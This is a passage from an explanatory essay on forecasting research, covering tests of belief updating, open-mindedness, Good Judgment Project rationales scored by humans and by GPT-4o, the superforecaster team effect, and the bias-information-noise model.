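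A different test, from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), gives the opposite impression. It starts from the idea that a rational person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she might make later, weighted by how likely she is to make each one. This allows long runs in one direction. In the earlier example of a clash in the South or East China Sea, a forecaster who starts at 20% has a 10% chance of seeing a clash within two months and going to 100%, and a 90% chance of seeing none and going down to about 11%. These average out at 20%, so she can keep lowering her forecast while there is no clash, as long as she is ready to raise it sharply if one happens.

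The test compares two quantities. Movement is the square of each change in belief, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. If a belief goes from *p* to *q*, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

For a rational person, *q* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Over many revisions, their beliefs should therefore move exactly as much as their uncertainty falls. Augenblick and Rabin's example is the chance that two coin tosses will both come up heads, which starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands heads, the belief goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. If it lands tails, the belief drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. The average of the two is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

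The forecaster in the Assad example passes the test. Her revisions and the final drop from 9% to 0% add up to a movement of 0.178, which is close to her initial uncertainty of 0.1875. But one series of forecasts proves little, because a rational person's movement on any one question can be well above or below the average.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 GJP forecasters and 291 events. Beliefs moved 20% more than they should have, and 64% of forecasters moved too much. Among people who made many forecasts, those who moved too much in one half of the year tended to do so in the other half too (correlation 0.71). Careless entries would add movement, but the researchers calculated that only implausibly large errors could explain the result, with a standard deviation of 13 points for forecasts near 50%.

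Forecasters can move too much without overreacting to news. The right-hand side of the formula is positive whenever a belief moves back towards 50%, which happens when someone starts out overconfident and then corrects it. If a forecaster says 90% when the evidence supports only 60%, and later comes down to 65%, the test counts this as far too much movement, even though she still hasn't moved far enough. So people can move too much in total because they start in the wrong place, and still stop slightly short with their last revision.

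Even someone who never revises a forecast can fail Augenblick and Rabin's test, because they counted the outcome of each question as a final change of belief to 0% or 100%. Someone like Ben, who stays at 90% on events that happen only half the time, therefore has a lot of movement when the questions close. These final jumps don't fully explain the excess movement, which rose from 20% to 32% when Augenblick and Rabin left the outcomes out.

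When Atanasov and colleagues ran the test on their 515 forecasters, people who rarely updated had more excess movement (0.044) than people who updated often (0.024). This may be because much of the excess came from poor forecasts that nobody corrected in time, rather than mainly from reacting to every headline. Forecasters who made small updates were close to the ideal of zero (0.006), and those who made large updates were furthest from it (0.074).

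Forecasters may also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). Rounding could contribute to it in a forecasting tournament. News that is 1.1 times as likely if an event is coming as if it isn't should move a forecast from 50% to about 52%, so a person who thinks in steps of ten points must either ignore it or overreact. Apart from no change, the most common changes in GJP were 10 points and 5 points.

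### Are open-minded people better at updating?

Atanasov and colleagues had scores for actively open-minded thinking for about 380 of their forecasters, and those with higher scores updated more often. With intelligence, political knowledge, training and the size of their updates held equal, forecasters who scored one standard deviation higher updated 0.12 standard deviations more often on average, or roughly one extra forecast for every ten questions. Political knowledge had a slightly stronger link with update frequency (0.18).

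Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) did not predict how much people changed their forecasts at each update or how often they re-entered their old number. Of the tests, only intelligence predicted either habit. More intelligent people made smaller changes, which fits with their making better first forecasts.

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) added nothing detectable to accuracy once the researchers controlled for how people updated. Its coefficient was −0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.010, compared with −0.064 for intelligence. The regression also included intelligence and political knowledge, so this result can't be attributed to updating alone. Multiplying AOT's link with update frequency (0.12) by update frequency's link with accuracy (0.06) suggests that open-minded people gained about 0.007 on the standardized scale by updating more often. That is negligible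 next to the 0.5 gap between people who made small, frequent changes and the average.

*How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, a Scientific American article by Atanasov, compares frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise. These forecasters were knowledgeable, open-minded and hard-working, and they became more accurate as a question went on. People who updated in small steps were more like the hare, because they did well on reasoning tests and made accurate first forecasts without unusual effort. The best forecasters updated often and in small steps.

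Atanasov also criticises a common job interview question, which asks candidates to describe a time they changed their mind. Most people describe a sudden revelation, but he argues that a jump from 40% to 80% may only mean that someone overreacted to the latest news. By Bayes' rule, that jump requires evidence that is six times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't. A dark sky at noon might be strong enough evidence of rain, but few news stories are strong enough evidence of a coup. An interviewer who rewards dramatic reversals may therefore be choosing people whose first opinions were bad.

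A later survey came closer than AOT to asking about attachment to beliefs. *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022) reports on a 2021 contest on Good Judgment Open, the public forecasting site run by Good Judgment. Adam Grant, the psychologist who wrote *Think Again*, took part. His book contrasts people who preach to protect their sacred beliefs with people who test their ideas as scientists do. In the survey, 584 forecasters answered ten multiple-choice questions whose options matched these and other mindsets.

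People who gave more "preacher" answers updated less often (a correlation of −0.15) and were less accurate (0.12 with the error score). Those who gave more "scientist" answers updated slightly more (0.10) and were slightly more accurate (−0.08, just short of statistical significance). These links are about as weak as the one between AOT and accuracy in GJP. Answers also varied greatly by topic. Asked about changing their minds, 95% chose the scientist's answer, but only 58% did so when asked about their political views, where 36% answered as preachers. Stanovich and Toplak worry about this gap in AOT scales.

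### Would the pattern hold on other questions?

The 2021 contest also tested updating, with 2,274 people forecasting 25 questions about politics, COVID-19, commercial spaceflight, the Olympics and other current events. Those who made a single forecast on a question had an average Brier score of 0.46 (lower is better), and those who revised it once had 0.33. Later forecasts can use newer information, so Karvetski also compared forecasts that different people made on the same question on the same day. Revised forecasts scored 0.278, 23% lower than the 0.362 for first forecasts. Among people who had only recently joined the site, the difference was 40%.

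These comparisons can't show that revising made people more accurate, because those who come back to a question probably care more about it than those who don't. It is fairer to compare each person's first forecast with their revised one. Karvetski examined 1,921 cases in which someone revised a first forecast within 30 days, and found that same-day changes brought the largest improvement, even though little news can arrive in a few hours. Going by their comments, some people had misread the question or used the website wrongly, some had read other forecasters' opinions, and some had done more research. Only the last two reasons have much to do with holding a belief loosely.

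The advantage of updating in small steps may depend on how often the status quo holds. Among GJP questions that asked about a change from the status quo, 77% ended without one. Atanasov and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where timing mattered and nothing changed, which made up 73% of the total. On these questions, forecasters who updated in smaller steps tended to be more accurate (a coefficient of 0.087). On the remaining questions, the coefficient was only 0.028, which could be due to chance. Only 165 people had answered enough of them, so that estimate is imprecise.

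The researchers conclude that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change, and they point out that the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. Their figures support this better for the frequency of updates than for their size, since the coefficient for frequency was about the same in both sets of questions (−0.053 and −0.045). They accept that the findings may not apply where decisive news is common, as in sport, where one goal can sharply change the odds, or in drug trials, where results arrive in a few highly informative batches. A forecaster who moved only five points after a successful trial would be updating too little.

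Frequent updating may also have diminishing returns. Among the 175 superforecasters, the link between small steps and accuracy was as strong as among ordinary forecasters, but the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and not statistically significant. This may be partly because the group was small, but superforecasters also already made about five forecasts per question, and a sixth probably helps less than a second. Too many revisions could reduce accuracy if people start reacting to uninformative news.

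People's motives matter as well. Atanasov and colleagues cite a study by Fildes and colleagues of experts who adjusted statistical models' forecasts. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, and large ones made them better. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that experts in a company may make small changes to look careful and competent, while GJP's volunteers competed only on accuracy. An employer who rewarded frequent, small revisions could easily get many revisions and no gain in accuracy.

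The researchers also acknowledge that their mostly American volunteers had few strong feelings about who would lead Zimbabwe. It is much less clear how the same people would revise a forecast about a party they had voted for all their lives.

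## What do their written reasons show?

GJP encouraged participants to explain their forecasts in short notes, called rationales. Researchers can use these to see how people handled evidence against their view on a particular question, without asking them to describe themselves.

People's reports of their own reasoning can be a poor guide to it. GJP taught forecasters to look for a comparison class, a set of similar past cases showing how often such events happen. In the fourth season, forecasters ticked a box if they had used one. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to judge this from forecasters' written reasons. The program's judgements had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy (scored so that higher is better), compared with 0.15 for the ticked boxes. The two measures correlated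 at only 0.29, so many people must have ticked the box without describing any past cases, or described them without ticking it.

### "However" and "moreover"

The same researchers measured dialectical complexity, the extent to which forecasters weighed considerations that pointed in different directions, typically signaled by "however". They also measured elaborative complexity, which means adding reasons for the same conclusion and is typically signaled by "moreover". The distinction resembles the one between foxes and hedgehogs. A program scored both from 1 to 7, along with a general measure called integrative complexity.

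One question in a 2019 IARPA contest was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile that summer. One forecaster expected a launch because the country had no fear of testing and would want to annoy its opponents. That rationale scored 1.5 for integrative complexity. Another forecaster, whose rationale scored 4, argued that North Korea might feel forgotten and return to its 2017 tactics, but that too much attention could get it into trouble with China, so a launch was possible but not very likely.

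Among 485 paid online workers in that contest, accuracy correlated at 0.20 with dialectical complexity and at 0.18 with the use of comparison classes. Its correlation with elaborative complexity was only 0.11, about the same as with the length of the rationale (0.12). In GJP's four seasons, the correlations were 0.28 for dialectical complexity and 0.32 for comparison classes. Both are much stronger than the correlation of about 0.10 between accuracy and scores on GJP's open-mindedness questionnaire.

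Superforecasters scored highest on dialectical complexity, partly because they wrote more. In the fourth season their rationales averaged 83 words, compared with 54 for trained members of ordinary teams and 28 for untrained people working alone. The researchers' regressions separate the effect of length from that of style. Each extra word adds about 0.006 to the dialectical score, training adds 0.04, teamwork 0.08 and being a superforecaster 0.09. These figures imply an average score of about 1.5 for an untrained individual, 1.8 for a trained member of an ordinary team and 2.0 for a superforecaster. More than half of the gap between superforecasters and trained team members comes from length.

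On the general complexity scale, a 2 means that the writer hints at other views, and a 3 means that the writer develops at least two views. The typical superforecaster's note therefore acknowledges another side but says little about it. Superforecasters also used comparison classes slightly more than others did. After adjusting for length, the difference was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no larger than the effect of training or teamwork. A model that used all the text measures could distinguish a superforecaster's rationale from one by a trained member of an ordinary team only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

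GJP assigned people to ordinary teams at random, so the effect of teamwork shows that the use of "however" depends on the audience as well as the writer. People who expect a teammate to object may deal with the objection in advance. GJP also told some forecasters that it would judge how well their rationales followed its guidelines. Knowing this made them write about 21 more words per rationale but improved their accuracy by only 0.04 on the standardized scale, while teamwork added about 9 words and improved accuracy by 0.18. People can evidently learn to write explanations that look more careful without forecasting much better.

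Cautious wording is an even less reliable sign. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 Good Judgment Open users. The best forecasters made more uncertain statements, used less emotional language and wrote more about the past. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were associated with good forecasters, and "it will be" and "will continue to" with poor ones. But in GJP, words like "maybe" and "perhaps" had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), and trained forecasters used them less, possibly because they had learned to express uncertainty as precise percentages.

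### Sixty patterns scored by a language model

Counting words can miss a great deal, since people can weigh two sides without writing "however". In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to read the rationales. They drew up sixty reasoning patterns from research on judgement, described each in a sentence or two, and for nearly all of them predicted whether the pattern would go with better or worse forecasts. GPT-4o then scored every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern, depending on how clearly the pattern was present.

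The researchers registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance, which limited their freedom to choose the analysis that looked best. They started with 424,764 GJP rationales and kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words. They dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of these texts and used LASSO, which gives weak predictors a weight of zero, to combine the other fifty into a single score. They always fitted the weights on one part of the data and tested them on another.

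For single forecasts, they measured accuracy against the median of up to 11 forecasts other people had just made on the same question. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with this measure. Across the 1,770 cases in which someone had written at least ten usable rationales in a season, the person's average score correlated at 0.51 with their accuracy. By the bell-curve formula from earlier, the better of two forecasts would have the higher score about 56% of the time, and the better of two forecasters would have the higher average about 67% of the time. For the older text methods, including the programs from the 2022 study, the correlations were only 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters. The correlations for single forecasts are lower mainly because of luck, which averages out over many questions.

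GPT-4o might have learned in training how events between 2011 and 2015 turned out and given lower scores to people who were wrong. To check, the researchers applied the same weights to 42,809 rationales from a newer experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The correlations were 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so exposure to the outcomes in training can't explain most of the result.

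Still, 0.51 doesn't measure the value of good reasoning alone, because the score partly reflects who was in a team. One of the largest positive weights for forecasters went to agreeing with a teammate, and GJP's teams were more accurate than people working alone. In a comparison across seasons, the score predicted accuracy about as well as the size of people's updates did (0.55 against 0.57), and less well than their accuracy in the previous season (0.70).

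### The patterns closest to attachment

Seven of the sixty patterns relate to how people hold their beliefs. The table gives each pattern's weight in the combined score. A weight is the expected change in accuracy when that pattern is one standard deviation stronger and all the others stay the same. A positive weight means greater accuracy. The forecast and forecaster columns use different accuracy scales, so the sizes of their weights are not comparable.

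| Pattern | What GPT-4o looked for | Predicted link with accuracy | Weight for forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation Bias | Evidence for a favoured outcome, with no search for evidence of others | Negative | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Extreme Confidence | Claims that the event "will" or "will not" happen, or is nearly certain | Negative | −0.019 | 0 |
| Actively Open Minded | Willingness to look for contrary evidence and change one's mind | Positive | 0 | 0.003 |
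| Dialectical Reasoning | Considerations that point to different conclusions | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions to Update | Future events that would change the forecast | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Wallowing in Uncertainty | Complaints that the situation is too complex to forecast | Negative | 0 | 0.011 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Claims that the outcome is inevitable or impossible | None | 0.011 | 0.014 |

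Clinging to a view was easier to detect than openness. "Confirmation Bias" and "Extreme Confidence" both had negative simple correlations with accuracy, for forecasts and for forecasters, while LASSO gave "Actively Open Minded" almost no weight. The weights are a poor guide to how much each pattern matters, because the patterns overlap. If a forecaster looks for contrary evidence in a rationale, it will probably also count as dialectical and score low for confirmation bias. LASSO may therefore drop a pattern that correlates with accuracy on its own. For example, "Extreme Confidence" has a weight of zero for forecasters despite its negative correlation.

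Overlap can even reverse a sign. Suppose that extreme confidence correlates at −0.10 with accuracy, that claims of inevitability correlate at −0.04, and that the two patterns correlate at 0.7 with each other. In an ordinary regression with just these two, the weight for inevitability is

(−0.04 − 0.7 × −0.10) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.06

In this example, the positive weight means only that, among equally overconfident writers, those who use "inevitable" do slightly better. People who call things inevitable are still less accurate overall. The numbers are invented, but "Extreme Confidence" and "Inevitable or Impossible" are defined so similarly that a similar effect may explain their opposite signs in the table.

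Some claims of impossibility are correct. For example, a treaty that takes months to ratify can't come into force next week. The researchers made no prediction about such language because it may reflect either justified confidence or exaggeration. Superforecasters tend to reject belief in fate, but a person can do so and still think a particular deadline is impossible to meet.

Simple correlations are safer to interpret. Forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.12, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. People who complain may be more aware of how little they know, which would keep them from giving extreme probabilities, the ones that hurt accuracy scores most when wrong. The correlation is weak, about the same as the one for GJP's open-mindedness questionnaire, so it doesn't justify recruiting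 people because they complain.

Of the 36 patterns that correlated with forecasters' accuracy at a strict level of significance, 34 did so in the predicted direction. One of the two exceptions was adjusting a baseline probability upwards. Neither "Actively Open Minded" nor "Conditions to Update" was an exception, so each either went with greater accuracy or had a correlation below about 0.08, too small to be significant in a sample of this size.

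### Weak reasoning is easier to spot than excellent reasoning

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by their combined score. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 on the standardized scale across the lowest three groups, from −0.19 to 0.05, compared with 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three. For single forecasts, nearly all the improvement came in the bottom third.

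An employer could use written rationales to screen out people who rely on gut feeling or notice only the evidence they like. Rationales would be less help in choosing superforecasters from a group of competent people. Good forecasters commonly show no obvious attachment to their beliefs, so this can't explain why a few of them are exceptional.

Human readers were worse than the language model at judging forecast accuracy from GJP's rationales. In the fourth season, other forecasters rated rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they followed GJP's guidelines. Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, against 0.23 for the combined score. The comparison is a little unfair to the raters, who saw only the text, while GPT-4o also saw the forecaster's probability. When the researchers averaged each forecaster's ratings,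 the gap was smaller (0.40 against 0.50) and could have been due to chance.

Readers mostly rewarded length. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the ratings but had almost no relationship with forecast accuracy. Readers also barely marked people down for extreme confidence, although it was the strongest sign of a bad forecast when the researchers used the same patterns to predict accuracy. A long, factual and completely certain rationale could therefore get high ratings and still accompany a bad forecast. Raters also often disagreed with one another, and two people's ratings correlated at 0.33 on average.

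In the newer experiment, people rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts. These ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the combined score did (0.19 against 0.16), but they were still worse at identifying good forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). Length was again the strongest influence on the ratings.

### What a short text leaves out

A 35-word rationale can't contain everything its writer considered. Forecasters may leave out reasons that are hard to put into words, or make up reasons after choosing a number. GPT-4o's scores for the rationales also depend on how researchers ask for them. When it judged each pattern separately instead of all sixty together, only 60% of its scores stayed the same, and it rated 497 of 500 rationales as clearly failing to match their forecasts, which is absurd.

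A bigger problem for judging attachment is that both research teams used only the first rationale each person wrote on a question, before there was an earlier forecast to defend. This was reasonable, because later notes were often formalities. The stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times in GJP's data. But first rationales show how people form an opinion, and attachment matters most when people have to give up an opinion they already hold.

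The rationales also provide little evidence about forecasters' deepest convictions. Expressions of political preference and disagreement with a teammate each appeared in fewer than 1% of them. Forecasters may have had few political preferences, or they may have thought it unwise to mention them.

Forecasters' written reasons can also differ from how they update their forecasts. Ben, who kept his ceasefire forecast at 90% whatever happened, might write a balanced note such as "The shelling is worrying, however both sides want peace." A program would count this as dialectical reasoning. Anna might write only "Shelling, so down to 75%", which is too short for either study to include.

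Researchers could measure attachment more directly by comparing forecasters' written reasons with their later forecasts. When a forecaster writes that she would go below 50% if the general resigned, GJP's data show whether she did so after the resignation. The "Conditions to Update" pattern already identifies such statements, and checking whether forecasters followed through would test their willingness to revise, much as Tetlock tested his experts against their own odds.

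## Is it the disposition that makes them accurate, or effort, ability and surroundings?

According to Tetlock and Gardner, nothing predicts who will become a superforecaster better than perpetual beta, by which they mean how strongly a person is committed to revising their beliefs and getting better. They call it "roughly three times as powerful a predictor as its closest rival, intelligence". A 2015 Econlib review of their book treats this passage as the main point.

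### What perpetual beta measures

GJP mostly measured forecasters' behaviour, not their commitment to improving themselves. Mellers and colleagues expected accurate forecasters to have what the psychologist Carol Dweck calls a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. They did not ask volunteers how committed they were, but looked at how many questions they tried, how often they updated their forecasts, and how long they looked at a question before answering. The number of questions tried had no significant correlation with accuracy (0.07), so the case for perpetual beta rests mainly on updating.

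The book's wording shifts from behaviour towards character. The passage on perpetual beta comes from chapter 8, which also describes a growth mindset as "essential", according to extracts from CXO Advisory. Another passage, reproduced by Principus (2022), leaves out updating and describes "commitment to self-improvement" as the strongest predictor of performance. A reader could easily conclude that psychologists had measured people's desire to improve and found it three times as important as their intelligence.

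The published figures do not give a ratio of three either:

| Comparison | Updating often | Intelligence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with accuracy, two seasons | −0.49 | −0.22 | 2.2 |
| Variation in accuracy accounted for | 24% | 5% | 5 |
| Regression on separate questions, four seasons | −0.060 | −0.064 | 0.9 |

The first two rows come from Mellers and colleagues, who combined three reasoning tests into one intelligence score. The last row comes from Atanasov and colleagues, whose regression also included the size of people's updates. Someone one standard deviation better than average on both the frequency and the size of updates would gain about 0.165, or 2.6 times as much as someone one standard deviation more intelligent. That is close to Tetlock and Gardner's ratio, though it compares two habits with one ability. Their book may also rely on a different analysis, since its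 claim is about who became a superforecaster, and Mellers and colleagues excluded superforecasters from their analysis.

Even a ratio of exactly three would not show that perpetual beta causes accuracy. Updating is part of forecasting, and people who return to a question can use news that arrived after their first answer. As described earlier, the effect of updating disappears when researchers score only first forecasts. A measure taken during a task usually predicts success better than a test taken before it, just as attendance at training predicts a runner's times better than a personality questionnaire.

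### Hard work and ability

Frequent updating could simply be a sign of effort. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent updaters also accessed more information. GJP did not pay for accuracy. Everyone who forecast on at least 25 questions received the same $150 in the first season and $250 in the second, so people who kept returning must have enjoyed the task or cared about their ranking.

Time spent on a question was another sign of effort, but it correlated at only 0.15 with updating, so the people who spent longest were often not those who revised most. Based on the published correlations, holding time constant only reduces the correlation between updating and accuracy from −0.49 to −0.47. However, the website recorded only how long people viewed a question there, not time spent reading about the subject elsewhere, so this calculation probably underestimates the role of effort.

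Neither measure can distinguish a hard worker from someone weakly attached to their beliefs. Ben might read about the ceasefire every day and still refuse to lower his 90% forecast. The best evidence on people like him is how often forecasters re-entered their old number, which was only weakly linked to accuracy once researchers accounted for how often people forecast. Returning to a question seems to matter more than being willing to change the forecast, although most people who returned did change it.

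Intelligence and knowledge might also explain both a forecaster's habits and their accuracy. A forecaster who understands how the UN Security Council works can see at once which news matters, and so revises more easily and makes better forecasts. Mellers and colleagues' data support this only in part. Updating correlated at 0.17 with the Raven's test and at 0.19 with the second political knowledge test. Holding both tests constant weakens the link between updating and accuracy only from −0.49 to −0.45. Better tests would probably weaken it further, but they would have to be far better to remove it.

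Some of the benefit of ability seems to come through updating. In Mellers and colleagues' structural model, how often people updated their forecasts accounts for about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy, and about two fifths of the link between political knowledge and accuracy. The model assumes that ability leads to updating, and knowledgeable people may enjoy the task more and so put more effort into it. But the researchers point out that the influence could also run the other way, because people who become absorbed in the task may learn more about politics.

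### What joining an elite team does

After their promotion, superforecasters entered more than twice as many forecasts per question as other people. By then they were working in elite teams, which might have created the habit, so it may not be part of their character.

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) used GJP's promotion cutoff to estimate the effect of joining a superforecaster team. GJP promoted the top 2% after the first season rather than people chosen at random, but those just above and just below the cutoff were about equally good, and a few lucky forecasts could have decided which side each was on. Slate Star Codex had similarly noted that the name "superforecaster" suggests a distinct kind of person, although 2% is only where GJP chose to draw the line.

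The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which relies on this arbitrariness. They plotted each person's second-season accuracy against their first-season accuracy. If an invitation to an elite team had no effect, second-season accuracy should rise smoothly across the cutoff. If it helped, accuracy should jump at the cutoff.

The estimated jump was 0.265 on the standardized scale (standard error 0.035), so the effect probably lies between about 0.20 and 0.33. That is nearly as large as the standard deviation of accuracy among ordinary forecasters (0.29), and would lift an average forecaster above roughly 80% of the others. The estimate covers everyone invited, including those who declined, so the effect of actually joining was probably larger.

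The design can't show which part of the invitation helped. New members got strong teammates, a flattering title and training in probability, which was new to some of them. The analysis also covers only people who answered at least 30 questions in the second season. If the invitation kept some people in the tournament who would otherwise have lost interest, the groups on either side of the cutoff would no longer be quite alike. The result applies to people near the cutoff, not to the very best forecasters, who might have done well in any surroundings.

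Surroundings explain much of how superforecasters performed after promotion, but they can't explain how people reached the top 2%. Elite teams didn't create the general link between updating and accuracy either. Atanasov and colleagues found that link among people who worked alone, and they included future superforecasters only for the seasons before their promotion.

### Success, luck and interviews with winners

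Accuracy may cause the habits. Someone near the top of the leaderboard may be more relaxed about being wrong, because admitting a mistake does little harm to their standing. They also have more reason to keep checking the news than someone near the bottom. Atanasov and colleagues' use of separate halves of each person's questions does not rule this out, because they split the questions at random instead of by date, so success on one half could encourage updating on the other.

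But one of their results counts against the idea that success encourages updating. People whose first forecasts were good generally ended up with good scores, yet they did not update more often.

Luck is a poor explanation for the link, because luck on one set of questions does not carry over to another. But it does affect how superforecasters are described as people. If about 30% of them lost their place within a year, as Kokotajlo reads the figures, any group of new superforecasters probably included some who had been lucky, and they would credit their success to their habits as readily as the others.

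Interviews with winners also lack a comparison group. In Karvetski's survey of Good Judgment Open, 95% of ordinary forecasters gave the open-minded answer about changing their minds. Even if every superforecaster said they were glad to change theirs, they would be only 1.05 times as likely to say so as ordinary forecasters, which is almost no evidence that the attitude sets them apart. The stories in *Superforecasting* are useful illustrations of how weak attachment works, but they can't show that it made these people win.

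### Bias, information and noise

Another way to look for the source of superforecasters' advantage is to ask what kind of error they avoid. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) presents a statistical model, BIN, that divides forecasting errors into bias, lack of information and noise.

They explain the parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster estimates the chance of two heads. With nothing else to go on, she should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her forecasts then vary with the outcome, which is *information*. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, her forecasts will be too high on average, which is *bias*. If she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first, she will also say 50% or 0%, but her forecasts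 will vary independently of the outcome, which is *noise*.

The expected Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1, show how much each of these matters here:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Learns the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Learns the first toss, but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0% or 60% | 0.130 |
| Hears about an unrelated toss and believes it is relevant | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

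The noisy forecaster does worse than someone who knows nothing.

World politics has no coin, so the model imagines adding up every signal, past and future, that bears on an event. The event happens if the total, *Z*, is above zero. A forecaster has an impression, *X*, of that total, based on the signals they noticed, some of them irrelevant. Both quantities follow bell curves, and *Z* has a variance of 1. Then:

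bias = average of *X* − average of *Z*

information = covariance of *X* and *Z*

noise = variance of *X* − information

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything. The forecaster turns the impression, *X*, into a probability with the formula Φ(*X* / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula assumes that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for them, and nobody could detect either from their forecasts.

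Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to GJP's yes-or-no questions that were open for no more than 180 days. They reworded the outcomes so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and compared groups using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question was resolved. Here are the results for superforecasters and trained members of ordinary teams:

| | Trained ordinary teams | Superforecasters | Resulting cut in Brier score |
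|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.22 | −0.09 | 10.0% |
| Information | 0.44 | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Noise | 0.65 | 0.28 | 16.9% |

Noise accounts for about half of the advantage (16.9 of the 33.3 points), bias for 30% and information for 19%. Noise also accounts for half of superforecasters' larger advantage over untrained people working alone.

Dividing the credit takes care because the three parts interact. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing and randomly says 0% or 100% about an event with a 50% chance has an expected score of 0.5. If he gets perfect information first, his score doesn't improve until the noise is removed, so removing the noise gets credit for the whole improvement. If the noise is removed first, he says 50% and scores 0.25, and information then gets credit for the remaining 0.25. The researchers averaged over all possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley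 value, which in this example gives noise 0.375 and information 0.125.

The split is approximate, despite the decimals, and the model does not identify what caused the superforecasters' advantage. The two groups' actual scores were 0.14 and 0.08, a drop of around 40%, but the model accounts for a drop of only 33%. Under the model, there is a 73% probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams, while it is practically certain that they had less noise and more information. Their low noise is also partly a result of how GJP selected them, because people cannot reach the top 2% with erratic forecasts.

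Satopää and colleagues conclude that earlier accounts, including Tetlock's own, overrated superforecasters' ability to pick up subtle clues in the news. "Discipline may matter more than creativity here", they write. This may seem to imply that resisting bias, including bias towards one's own beliefs, contributes only a little to their accuracy.

That would be a misreading, because "bias" in the model means only a group's general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the probability of change. Suppose that each member of a group has a favourite country and adds 20 points to the chance of anything that would help it. On a question about a border dispute, some members' forecasts would be too high and others' too low. Over many questions the group might show no overall tilt, and these errors would count as noise, as overconfidence does. Tetlock's hedgehogs would look noisy rather than biased,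 because their large errors cancelled out when he averaged them.

In the BIN model, Ben's refusal to react to the shelling would count as a lack of information, or as noise if he had started from a hunch. Attachment would count as bias only if most people were attached to the same kind of outcome, such as dramatic change. The BIN results are therefore compatible with superforecasters winning partly because they resist myside bias, but equally compatible with their being more careful with numbers or following the same method every time. The results count against the idea that loosening one's beliefs is enough to make someone accurate, because a person who changes his forecast whenever a teammate objects is not attached to it at all, yet his forecasts are noisy.

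### When it is cheap to drop a belief

GJP's tournament made it unusually easy to admit error. It recalculated everyone's scores whenever a question closed, and the average volunteer in Mellers and colleagues' study answered 121 questions in two years. Scoring one full point worse on a single question would worsen that volunteer's average by only 0.008. Horowitz and colleagues note that team members used usernames and that most did not reveal their real names. Teams had no appointed leaders, and anyone who disagreed with their team could enter a different forecast and wait to see who was right.

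Professionals face pressures that the volunteers did not. Mellers and colleagues describe how intelligence analysts became readier to raise the alarm after they were criticised for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, then more reluctant after critics blamed them for seeing weapons in Iraq that were not there. The Brier score penalises both kinds of error equally, so volunteers had no reason to adjust their forecasts to avoid whichever error had last been criticised.

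Anonymity alone does not seem to make it easy for people to change their minds. Tetlock promised his 284 experts anonymity, and the hedgehogs among them still clung to their views. But they got no regular scores and had built careers on their theories, whereas the Good Judgment Project's volunteers had little at stake in most of its questions.

The setting may explain why GJP's forecasters look less attached to their beliefs than pundits do. It is a much weaker explanation of why some forecasters were more accurate than others, since everyone in the tournament faced the same scoring rule. The setting differed mainly for the elite teams, where status depended even more on accuracy.

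That status may have hurt their accuracy. Satopää and colleagues found that about ten days before questions were resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they put the chance of late surprises too low. The researchers suspect that ambition led them to give more extreme forecasts than they believed. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance can expect a score of 0.0475 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.0495 by saying 0.5%. But the exaggerated forecast scores better in the 95% of cases where the event doesn't happen, which may tempt someone who mainly wants to come first.

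### Studies that could separate the explanations

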